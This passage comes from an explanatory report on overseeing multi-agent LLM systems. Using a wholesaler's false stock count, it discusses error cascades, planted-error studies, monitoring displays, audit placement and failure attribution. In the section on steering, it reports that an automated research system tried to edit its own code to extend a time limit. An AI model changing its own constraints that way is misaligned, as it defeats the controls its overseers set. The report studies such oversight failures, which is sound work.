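S(t) = (1/n) Σ s_i(t)

The system has reached false consensus when S(t) stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. This definition covers only the outcome, which agents can reach without passing an error along. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report lists cascading failures separately from failures that agents share because they run on similar models. Agents could also reach false consensus if the meaning of a shared term gradually drifts.

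| Problem | Example at the wholesaler | What the trace shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error cascade | The stock agent passes on 1,400 and the others build on it | Many messages that descend from one false message | Check the original claim |
| False consensus among similar models | Several agents read M1 for themselves and all overlook "unconfirmed" | The same mistake several times, with no message that carried it | Use a different model, or a check that needs no model |
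| Drift in a shared term | "Available" means "on the shelf" to one agent and "ready to ship by Friday" to another | Messages that are each true in the sender's sense | Fix the definition of the term |

Agents with the same blind spots can make the same error independently. If the overseer assumes the error spread from one message, correcting that message won't fix the other agents' errors.

Drift is the least studied of these problems. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measures "semantic drift", but its score shows how far an answer has moved from the original question and wouldn't reveal that two agents use "available" in different senses.

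### The simplest model of a cascade

Suppose an error has to pass through four agents in a row, and each catches it with probability 0.2. It then survives with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The wholesaler also has four agents, but only the stock, planning and sales agents handle the count before M4 goes out. The transport agent's check comes after that, so the chance that the false promise reaches the customer is 0.8³, or about 51%.

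In this model, adding agents always makes the system safer. With ten in a row, only 11% of errors would remain. That conclusion depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real systems.

**Branching.** If the stock agent sends M2 to three planning agents, the probability that all three catch the error is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so at least one will act on it in 99.2% of cases. The chance that at least one notices the error is 49%, but this helps only if its warning reaches the others in time.

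A group chat creates loops, in which agents see the same claim again in later rounds. An agent that rejects the claim with probability 0.2 each time will reject it both times in two rounds only 4% of the time. An agent may also get its own claim back from a colleague and mistake it for independent support.

**Correlated agents.** Agents that each catch 20% of errors may catch different errors or the same ones. If they all catch the same ones, 80% of errors survive however many agents there are. With four copies of one model, anywhere from 41% to 80% of errors could survive, depending on how much their catches overlap.

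Xie and colleagues' model allows for branches and loops:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

Here β is the chance that a message from an agent with the error leads a reader to adopt it, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. a_ij equals 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise. The first part of the sum covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

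The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for a group in which all agents read one another's messages, so an agent that receives the error from one colleague has a 37% chance of adopting it. If three colleagues repeat the error, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The formula treats the three messages as independent attempts, even though three repetitions of M2 provide no more evidence than one.

The model also implies that a small error will begin to grow when β ρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. It is 4 for five agents who all read each other and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four others. It is zero for a one-way chain, so under this rule an error in a chain should never grow. Yet in the researchers' own five-agent chain, the planted text ended up in about 92% of the agents. The rule detects feedback, and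 a chain has none because the error only moves down the line. The rule is therefore no use for a sequence like M1 to M5, and Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor.

Their estimates of β also deserve some caution. In the main calibration, they planted a meaningless random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it. This measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe a claim.

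### What happened to planted errors

Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the first agent in six widely used frameworks, each with three or four agents. In five frameworks every agent adopted the error, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-control agent, but these agents didn't reliably stop the spread.

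The same researchers got a very different result when they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and looked only at the final output. The error rarely survived, except in one setting, where it survived at a rate of 46.7%. Claims that looked official survived far more often. M1 is closer to the first experiment, because the stock agent is supposed to trust the warehouse report.

Where the error entered also mattered. In two frameworks with a central agent, the researchers planted it in either that agent or one of the workers.

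| Framework | Error starts at the central agent | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% adoption | 15.9% adoption |
| LangGraph | 100% adoption | 9.7% adoption |

A central agent can therefore contain the mistakes of others while giving its own mistakes the widest possible audience.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar gap between shared and local errors. They had teams of agents answer questions that require facts from several documents, using three Qwen models and six team structures. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared, so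 a stronger model isn't necessarily more robust.

The wholesaler's problem is worse than it looks. M1 goes only to the stock agent, but the other agents have no other count to use, so they all depend on the same error once M2 has gone out. A fall of 2 to 4 points would be a poor guide to the effects.

### Central and independent agents

A central agent's effect on error rates also depends on what it checks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each do a separate part of a job and get it wrong with probability p. If any wrong part spoils the result and nobody checks, the whole job fails with probability

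1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With four agents and an error rate of 10% each, the whole job fails 34% of the time, 3.4 times the rate for a single agent. If a central agent catches three quarters of the errors before it combines the parts, each part has a 2.5% chance of still containing an error, and the whole job fails 9.6% of the time.

The same paper quotes measured amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. The first figure doesn't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so that reading would require a single agent to be wrong less than 6% of the time. It would also require at least 18 agents under the paper's own formula. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compares the two kinds of system, defines one amplification factor as a ratio of error rates and another as the extra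 work that coordination failures cause, so readers can confuse the two. A company that reads about an amplification factor should find out which definition applies.

The advantage of central coordination also depends on errors starting with the workers and on the central agent being able to detect them. If the central agent itself is working from false information, as in the CrewAI and LangGraph tests, its central position makes the problem worse.

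### Why errors sometimes shrink along a chain

Jamshidi and colleagues report that agents can remove errors as well as spread them. They had chains of two or three different models write about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, each working from the earlier answers. In 250 chains of three, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the last. Of the individual claims the researchers followed from one model to the next, 35.2% were corrected and 7.3% became worse. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted or distorted true statements.

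Part of the improvement probably comes from which model went last. In the main runs, each model's average matches the average for one position in the chain almost to the last digit, so the order seems to have been the same every time. A separate test varied the order. Chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). Even the chains ending with GPT-5.3 did better than the 0.418 it averaged when it went first, which suggests that revision helps, though less than the headline result implies.

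A plausible explanation for the contrast with the planted notice is that a second model's training covers photosynthesis well enough for it to correct the first, but doesn't cover whether a company has moved its data or how many units are on a shelf. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe runs with planted errors, which could have tested this, but give no results for them. The planning agent's training doesn't include the true stock count either, so the wholesaler can't expect the agent to correct the false one by reasoning longer.

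### What separates debates that recover from those that don't

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that debate a question over several rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that had more than one round and compared them with 500 successful debates.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
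|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Agreement before anyone has checked the answer | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong view of the question that persists | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover or accept a correction | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so the groups differed in what happened afterwards. The last row is less useful to an overseer than the gap in early agreement, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition failed to recover. Agreement problems became more common in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a case of this, in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and the group lost a correct minority view.

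When most agents were wrong at the start, the group ended up right in only about a third of cases. Teams of agents built on the same model recovered less often than mixed teams, although they had fewer communication problems. Increasing the team from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures. Giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts.

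The debates were between open-weight models that shared no files and made little use of tools, so the percentages won't apply to a wholesaler. But the comparison between adding agents and adding evidence fits the other studies. Xie and colleagues' reviewer agents had little to check the planted notice against, so two more reviewers would probably have changed little.

### Which failures call for which checks

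The best-known list of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it draws on 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. To look for these, an overseer can check, respectively, the tasks and roles given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the test that decides whether a job is finished.

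Each group's share depends on the systems studied. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares of 42%, 37% and 21% across more than 200 runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and put misalignment at 32%.

M2 is closest to the information withholding mode, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as a failure to share critical data with other agents. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, this mode's share was only 0.8%. Incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong result, distinguished failed runs from successful ones more clearly. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. A careless check can itself do harm, because later agents may treat the approval as evidence.

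MAST describes agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace, so it suits M1 to M3 better than M4, which goes to another company's agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that can arise only when agents have separate principals or private information.

### Where to put the checks

Checking everything takes a lot of resources and isn't always much better than checking selectively. Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between agents and splits each message into single claims. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed facts and blocks those that contradict them. They tried three ways of handling the remaining claims, which were uncertain, and compared them with asking each agent to review its own message.

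| Method | Final outputs free of the planted error | Tokens per usable, error-free output |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Mark uncertain claims and pass them on | 89% | 21,227 |
| Verify uncertain claims only from agents that combine, summarise or decide | 93% | 30,844 |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 |

Verifying everything cost nearly twice as much as the selective method and gained one percentage point. Blocking was essential, since with detection but no blocking, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. However, the program could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose, and a company will often have nothing comparable.

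Yu and colleagues offer another way to choose which agents to check. Their model, REPA, compares runs with and without a planted error to estimate how much upstream errors change each agent's input (A) and how much a changed input alters that agent's output (M).

change in input = A × changes upstream

change in output = M × change in input

If one agent passes on half of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, a quarter reaches the end. REPA multiplies such effects along each path and adds up the results for all paths. Its ranking of set-ups by how strongly errors would affect them had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents. The correlation averaged 0.81 across the ten question sets in the researchers' benchmark, ErrPropBench-10. REPA's predictions of the size of the effect were sometimes far off,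 so it is better for deciding where to look first than for estimating losses.

In one test, the researchers disabled the functions of some agents and then repaired only one. Repairing the agent REPA chose raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of the intact system. Repairing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because that agent may only be passing on damage from an earlier one. An overseer who puts the wholesaler's only check on the sales agent would make the same mistake.

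In a further test, giving retrieved documents to one agent that REPA had selected led to better answers and used fewer tokens than giving them to the first agents in the workflow. The questions contained no planted errors, so the test shows where extra information is most useful, which may not be where a false input is easiest to stop. The result therefore does not necessarily count against checking inputs as they enter the workflow.

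For the wholesaler, the cost of a late discovery settles the matter.

| Check before | What to compare | What someone has to undo if the check finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | The new count with the last confirmed count, deliveries and sales | Nothing |
| M3 | The planned offer with the status and limit in M1 | The stock agent's message |
| M4 | The promise with a recount | The plan and the instruction to the sales agent |
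| M5 | The truck booking with the stock actually reserved | A promise that the customer may already have passed on |
| Friday's delivery | The order with the units on the shelf | The promise, the trucks and the customer's own arrangements |

The false count is easiest to stop before M2. Suppose the last confirmed count was 160 units and the wholesaler has since sold 20 and received none. The count should then be 140, so a few lines of code can detect that 1,400 is ten times too many and request a recount of that product from the warehouse. The other agents get counts only through the stock agent, so this check protects every agent that uses those counts.

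If the check catches 90% of false counts, and each of the three agents before the customer catches 20% of those that reach it, about 5% of false counts reach the customer. Without the check, each agent would have to catch 63% to get the same result.

Some errors, such as a count of 170 instead of 140, will look plausible enough to pass the first check, and promising 170 units would still leave a customer short. The wholesaler therefore needs a second check before M4, the first step that it can't undo alone. A check that catches 90% of the remaining errors would reduce 5% to about 0.5%, but only if it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first. If it reads the same stock records, it may repeat the same mistake. If it asks the other agents, they will all confirm a number that came from M1, so for a promise of this size, someone should count the boxes.

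## Following the agents while they work

M4 goes out 35 seconds after M1. To stop M4, the overseer has to know within those 35 seconds that M1 contains a limit and that the planned offer breaks it. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators call this kind of knowledge situation awareness.

IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who described three levels in 1995. The table applies them to the wholesaler at 09:00:30, five seconds before the promise goes out.

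| Level | What it involves | What the overseer would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Noticing the relevant facts | M1 has the word "unconfirmed" and a limit of 500; M3 orders an offer of 1,000 |
| Understanding | Working out what they mean together | The offer exceeds the limit and depends on a count nobody has checked |
| Projecting | Anticipating what happens next | In a few seconds a customer will have a promise that the wholesaler may not be able to keep |

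Someone can read both M1 and M3 and still not connect them. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how much operators can take in and interpret. Putting more text on the screen can therefore make the second level harder, even if the text contains every relevant fact.

### Compatible pictures of the same stock

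The overseer also needs to know what information each agent is working from. That information is the text in the agent's context, which the harness can record.

Agents can share awareness without knowing all the same facts. The transport agent needs to know the load, the date and whether the order is firm, but it can book trucks without knowing the stock count. Two agents' understandings are compatible if they agree on every fact that both agents depend on, including how certain it is.

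| At 09:00:30 | Stock figure it works from | Evidence in its context | Where the picture differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | 1,400, unconfirmed, with a limit of 500 | M1 | Matches the warehouse report |
| Planning agent | 1,400 | M2 | No "unconfirmed" and no limit |
| Sales agent | At least 1,000, by implication | M3 | No count, no source and no limit |
| Transport agent | None | None yet | No conflict, since it has no task yet |

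A program that compared only the numbers would find no conflict between the stock agent and the planning agent, because both have 1,400. The program also has to compare the status and the limit.

Repairing M2 would make the pictures compatible, but they would all still contain the wrong count, so the overseer also needs the last confirmed count for comparison.

### What the display should show

Many monitoring screens show what agents are doing. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a dashboard that charts execution patterns, the agents' current states and how often people intervene. This can reveal a stuck agent or a bottleneck. At the wholesaler, the charts would probably look normal because every agent is running and every message arrives.

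*OrchVis* (2025) comes closer to what the wholesaler needs. Its display lets users check whether agents' goals fit together, move between an overview and the details, and resolve conflicts between agents. People who build these systems want such tools. In *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners and found mismatches between existing debugging tools and users' needs.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, argue that monitoring should highlight the few cues that let a person recognise a failure in time to act, but that many designs start from whatever data the system can easily supply. In a biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, an agent had to classify the leg movements of a walking fly, and the lead researcher checked its work with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. The two lines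 should alternate, and if they don't, he can see that something has already gone wrong without reading the agent's log.

In the same case, a quick check can miss an error. If the agent confuses two programming languages' numbering conventions, every label shifts by one video frame, but the plot still looks plausible.

For the wholesaler, the display could have five parts.

| Part of the display | What it would show at 09:00:30 |
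|---|---|
| Who relies on whom | M3 rests on M2, which rests on M1; no second source |
| Disputed facts | "1,400 available" (M2) beside "1,400 units, unconfirmed" (M1) |
| Open promises | A draft offer of 1,000 units; no stock reserved |
| Blockers | No more than 500 units before a recount; missing from M2 and M3 |
| Unusual changes | Stock ten times the expected figure of 140 |

The overseer would probably notice the last line first, and the others would help them decide what to do about it. But even a fast reader would struggle to use all this in five seconds, so the harness has to hold the draft offer, as it does with other promises that need approval.

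### Whether better displays help people find errors

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a display with three layers: the overall plan, the actions that make it up, and the individual log entries. A language model writes the summaries for the upper layers. Twelve developers each had 20 minutes per run to examine two failed runs of a team of agents, one with this display and one with a simpler version that showed only the log entries.

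| | Log entries only | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three people examining a run reported | 20% | 58% |

With DiLLS, the developers found more planning failures, such as steps the agents had skipped. Skipped steps are hard to see in a log because no entry marks them.

However, the study had no answer key, so it can't show how many of the reported failures were real. The higher agreement is encouraging, but it could also be because all three people read the same summary and so looked in the same places. The runs had also finished before anyone examined them. A person deciding about M4 while the agents wait would have much less than 20 minutes.

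*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. In its final study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered correctly. They used either an ordinary list of the agent's steps or a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

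| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People made 48 judgements with each display, so the difference in accuracy comes to two judgements. The published averages imply that in both, people using the ordinary display rejected a correct answer. The new display made people faster and more confident, but it didn't help them catch more errors, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

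With so few participants, the true effects could be much larger or smaller, and the increase in misplaced confidence is barely distinguishable from zero. Still, a company that judged its new display by its reviewers' confidence could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In an earlier round with three trial designs, people caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a checklist of requirements. A flowchart of M1 to M5 would also look reasonable, so showing the wording of M1 beside M2 would be more useful.

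### How much of the traffic one person can read

Suppose the wholesaler expands to 12 agents that each send 40 messages an hour, or 480 in total. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each message and does nothing else can read 120 an hour, or 25% of them, so reading them all would take four reviewers.

Passi and Singh cite a case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, or about 80 words each. Reading the whole exchange would take 45 minutes at 30 seconds per message, which is not a generous allowance.

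If the reviewer picks messages at random and three of them carry the same error, the chance that all three escape is

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.75³ ≈ 0.42

So the error gets past the reviewer in about 42% of cases, even if they recognise it whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they have a 12.5% chance of catching it in each message, and the chance that they miss it in all three is 0.875³, or about 67%.

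The wholesaler's chances would be worse still, because M2, M3 and M4 all look normal without M1. Each message therefore needs to appear with the sources it depends on. This adds reading time, so choosing the right messages matters more.

### Choosing messages by what they could cost

The simplest alternative to random selection is to sort messages into risk tiers. A person would see every message in the top tier, which might contain promises to outside parties, payments and attempts to lift a blocker. The middle tier might contain instructions that lead to costs inside the company, and the lowest tier might contain routine statements.

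Suppose 20 of the 480 messages are promises to customers, and checking each one against its sources takes two minutes. Checking every promise then takes 40 minutes of the reviewer's hour. In the other 20 minutes, the reviewer can read 40 of the remaining 460 messages, or about 9%, instead of the 25% that random selection would cover.

Like the earlier rules for approving promises, these tiers rest on judgement about possible losses, not on an experiment. They also depend on sorting messages correctly. M2's wording places it in the lowest tier, so the reviewer would probably see it only as one of the sources for M4.

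### Fixed rules that can stop a handoff

A program can apply simple rules to all 480 messages. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes one that compares each handoff with a record of what the workflow allows. If an agent applies a 40% discount where the contract permits 10%, the program can stop the handoff before the invoicing agent receives it. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same handoff and settings always produce the same decision.

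Elina, who works for the company that develops Maat, tested it in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. All the agents used the same model. The first version of her paper reported better results in every workflow. After publication, an audit found that some of the scoring had counted any early stop as a success, even when Maat had interrupted correct work. Elina then read all 94 stops.

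| Reason for the stop | Number |
|---|---|
| The planted error | 45 |
| Another genuine error | 13 |
| A case that an agent properly referred onwards | 1 |
| False alarm | 35 |

In hospital triage, 17 of 22 stops were false alarms. When Elina counted only the runs that finished or stopped for a verified error, scores improved by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and barely changed in the sixth. But when she counted unjustified stops as failures, the protected system did worse than the unprotected one in four of the six workflows, and she withdrew the claim that Maat had improved every workflow.

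The false alarms came from faults in the program. In 22 cases, warnings left over from earlier trials had switched it to its strictest setting, where it failed to recognise sources that the agents had supplied. In another eight, it treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. The wholesaler could make the same mistake with its handoff form, where "none recorded" is a valid entry for open commitments. Elina has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported a new live test.

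A company can avoid some of this trouble by first setting the rules to record problems without stopping anything. The wholesaler's ledger applies a rule of this kind when it compares offers with open limits. The rule would catch M4, but not a false count that broke no rule.

### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Some errors require a check of the meaning of several messages together. A language model can do this, but a model call for every message is expensive. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, choose a limited number of points at which a model reviews the work since the last audited point. They give each message u a weight:

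w(u) = rounds since the sender's last audit × (1 + number of later messages that depend on u)

The method then places an audit where it would remove the most unchecked weight from later messages. In a simple chain, the weight removed is the total weight up to and including the audited message, multiplied by the number of messages that follow from it.

Suppose every agent had its last audit one round ago, and M4 and M5 both follow from M3.

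| Message | Weight | Total weight so far | Later messages that depend on it | Unchecked weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| M2 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| M3 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| M4 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| M5 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

If only one audit were possible, the method would choose M2. This is a good choice, because the auditor would read M1 and M2 together and could see that the warning had disappeared. But M4 gets a score of zero, because no other message in the system depends on it. The formula doesn't include the consequences of breaking a promise to a customer. The method always audits the agent that produces the final result, but a sales agent may send a promise long before that result is ready. The wholesaler would have to add a separate rule to always check M4.

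Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 logic problems and instructed a fifth of the agents to corrupt the work. Without audits, accuracy fell from 92% to 39%.

| Share of possible points audited | Accuracy | Tokens used | False alarms in runs without corrupted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 6,900 | 0.0% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 82.0% | 8,010 | Not reported |
| 40%, chosen by the method | 86.0% | 8,180 | 4.7% |
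| 100% | 89.3% | 11,310 | 12.0% |

Most of the recovery in accuracy came from having audits at all. Randomly placed audits raised accuracy from 39% to 82%, and the method added another four points. The method's advantage was larger on open-ended research tasks, where it scored 0.902 and random placement scored 0.821. Auditing everything on those tasks raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 16% and scored slightly lower than the method, at 0.897.

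The auditors in these tests were all models. A person could use the same method to decide which messages to read, but the results don't show how well that would work.

### Comparing different model judges

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with other ways of using models as judges. For this comparison, the agents had to solve coordination problems, such as agreeing on a common answer, and a fifth of the agents were again corrupted.

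| Protection | How it works | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No checks | 0.441 | 39,500 |
| GuardAgent | Turns safety requirements into program checks | 0.574 | 42,800 |
| AuditAgent | Reviews the work once per round | 0.714 | 48,400 |
| TrinityGuard | Uses monitors assigned in advance | 0.763 | 55,000 |
| BRA-Audit | Audits selected points | 0.821 | 54,500 |
| PeerGuard | Has agents inspect one another's work | 0.836 | 65,800 |
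| Multi-Agent Debate | Has agents discuss their answers over several rounds | 0.866 | 76,100 |

With no corrupted agents and no protection, the system scored 0.816 and used 26,700 tokens, so every form of protection added substantially to token use. Debate scored higher than 0.816, presumably because the extra discussion also corrected ordinary mistakes.

These tests don't show that debate is the wholesaler's best protection, because four fifths of the agents in them were uncorrupted and could outvote the others. The wholesaler's agents all share the same false count, so a judge would need access to M1 and the last confirmed count.

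If the display marks M4 as "checked", it should also show what the judge compared it with, so that the overseer doesn't mistake the mark for evidence about the stock.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. One participant told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they "can shut [their] brain off when using these systems". Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In an earlier study, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a food order, although the shopping cart contained only two of them.

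Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when nearly everything works. A better stock agent would make fewer mistakes, but its overseer might be less likely to notice the remaining ones.

A related problem is approval fatigue, in which reviewers get so many requests that they approve them with less and less attention. False alarms make it worse. Suppose five of the 480 hourly messages contain a serious error, and a monitor catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 6% of the other messages. The reviewer then receives four genuine warnings and about 28 false ones.

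So only about one warning in eight is genuine. A reviewer who dismisses them all will be right almost 90% of the time and save a lot of effort, but will also dismiss any warning about M4. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the genuine share to more than one in five, which may do more to keep the reviewer attentive than a monitor that catches slightly more errors.

There is good reason to doubt that automation bias is inevitable. The experiment on displays was small, and its participants had no stake in the answers. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He, Kim and colleagues, reports that people can effectively supervise agents by inspecting and revising their plans. This seems compatible with the finding that attention to the process makes people too trusting, because the two studies concern different decisions. A person needs to judge the plan before work starts, but once the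 work is done, a sensible plan is little evidence that the agents carried it out correctly.

The wholesaler could also make it harder to approve a message without thinking. Before the display reveals the proposed 1,000 units, it could show M1 and prompt the reviewer to enter the largest quantity the company may offer. A reviewer who enters 500 will then see the conflict immediately. This fits Passi and Singh's call for deliberate friction at important points, but none of the studies above tested it. This step would also serve the AI Act's aim of limiting over-reliance, and the wholesaler can later plant errors to test whether it works.

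### How many agents one person can supervise

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants in their first study to run three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that didn't hit technical problems or run out of time, 16 ended with a wrong result. The study didn't include people who supervised one task at a time, so it can't show how many of these errors came from divided attention. Error rates also differed greatly between tasks, with one wrong result in nine attempts to order a pizza and ten in twelve attempts to compare ticket prices.

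A fixed limit such as "five agents per person" would make little sense, because one person can supervise many agents that rarely need a decision, but perhaps only two or three that constantly make promises to customers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers, found that the developers could treat live monitoring as optional because they gave their software agents fairly small tasks.

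A better starting point is the number of messages that have to wait for a person. Suppose the wholesaler's harness holds 5% of messages for review, and the reviewer takes an average of two minutes to decide on each. With twelve agents producing 24 held messages an hour, the reviewer would be busy for 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the time.

The remaining 12 minutes may look like spare capacity, but messages don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and some decisions take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a message:

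average wait = average decision time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time in which the reviewer is busy.

| Agents | Held messages per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 40% | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 12 to 14 agents more than triples the wait. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene, and in this model a few extra agents are enough to saturate it. The real limit is probably lower, because the model's reviewer never gets tired or takes a break. A long queue also gives human reviewers a reason to approve messages more quickly.

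### Setting limits before the work starts

The wholesaler can shorten the queue by preventing some problems. Passi and Singh call this steering and distinguish two kinds. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which tools an agent may use or how much it may spend. Guidance gives the agent context or divides a large task into smaller ones.

Guidance helps only if the agent follows it, so important limits belong in the configuration, and the agent must not be able to change them. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system, built by the company Sakana AI, that ran experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

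Steering also takes work because the overseer has to anticipate what could go wrong. Deciding when to steer involves trade-offs between effort, control and risk, as He and colleagues found. A limit on offers is probably worth the effort because the wholesaler can write it once and use it many times.

The wholesaler could build the warehouse's limit into the tool that the sales agent uses to make offers. The tool would then refuse an offer of 1,000 units and return the reason, and the planning agent could ask for a recount without waiting for a person. If measures like this cut the share of held messages from 5% to 2.5%, the reviewer for 12 agents would be busy 40% of the time instead of 80%, and the average wait would fall from eight minutes to 80 seconds.

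## Reconstructing what was said after a failure

Suppose nobody stopped M4, and on Friday the customer receives 140 units instead of 1,000. The overseer has to work out why from messages the agents exchanged days earlier. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure.

### From the broken promise back to its source

The overseer should copy the records first, because the agents are probably still running and may compact their contexts, overwrite shared files or update their memories before anyone has examined the records. The copy should include each agent's context, instructions, tool results and model version as well as the messages.

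Investigators need the contexts because an output alone often has more than one explanation. If the overseer had only M2, they couldn't tell whether the stock agent dropped the warning or never received it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 recorded failures whose logs contained agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of these failures.

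Next, the overseer puts the messages in causal order. For M1 to M5, the overseer can use the parent fields, whereas sorting by clock time would wrongly put M4 first. The overseer can then list each claim, who made it and who relied on it.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 1,400 units | Warehouse report (M1), as unconfirmed; stock agent (M2), as fact | The warehouse count; M1 | Stock, planning and sales agents |
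| Nobody may commit more than 500 units before a recount | Warehouse report (M1) | The warehouse's authority over stock | Nobody |
| The company can offer 1,000 units | Planning agent (M3), by implication | M2 | Sales agent |
| 1,000 units will arrive by Friday | Sales agent (M4) | M3 | The customer's agent |

The second row is the most revealing because three agents should have relied on that claim and none did. An overseer who listed only the claims agents used would miss this claim.

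The overseer then looks for the first unsupported claim, the one where a message first goes beyond its evidence. M3 supports M4, and M2 supports M3. But M2 is unsupported, because it states as settled a figure that was marked as unconfirmed in M1. The first false claim is earlier, in M1. Someone also has to ask the warehouse how 140 boxes became 1,400, because the agents' messages don't contain the answer.

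### Replaying the run with one step changed

The overseer now suspects M2 but has not proved that a better M2 would have prevented the promise. To test this with counterfactual replay, the overseer restores the system to the moment before the suspected step, changes that step and lets the agents continue. The replay must run in a separate copy of the system with a simulated customer, or the sales agent may send a second promise to the real one.

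The overseer should also replay the unchanged run, because agents can behave differently each time. In an invented example, the wholesaler replays four versions 20 times each and gets these results.

| Version | Runs that promise more than 500 units | Runs that promise more than 140 units |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 18 |
| M1 gives the true count of 140 | 0 | 0 |
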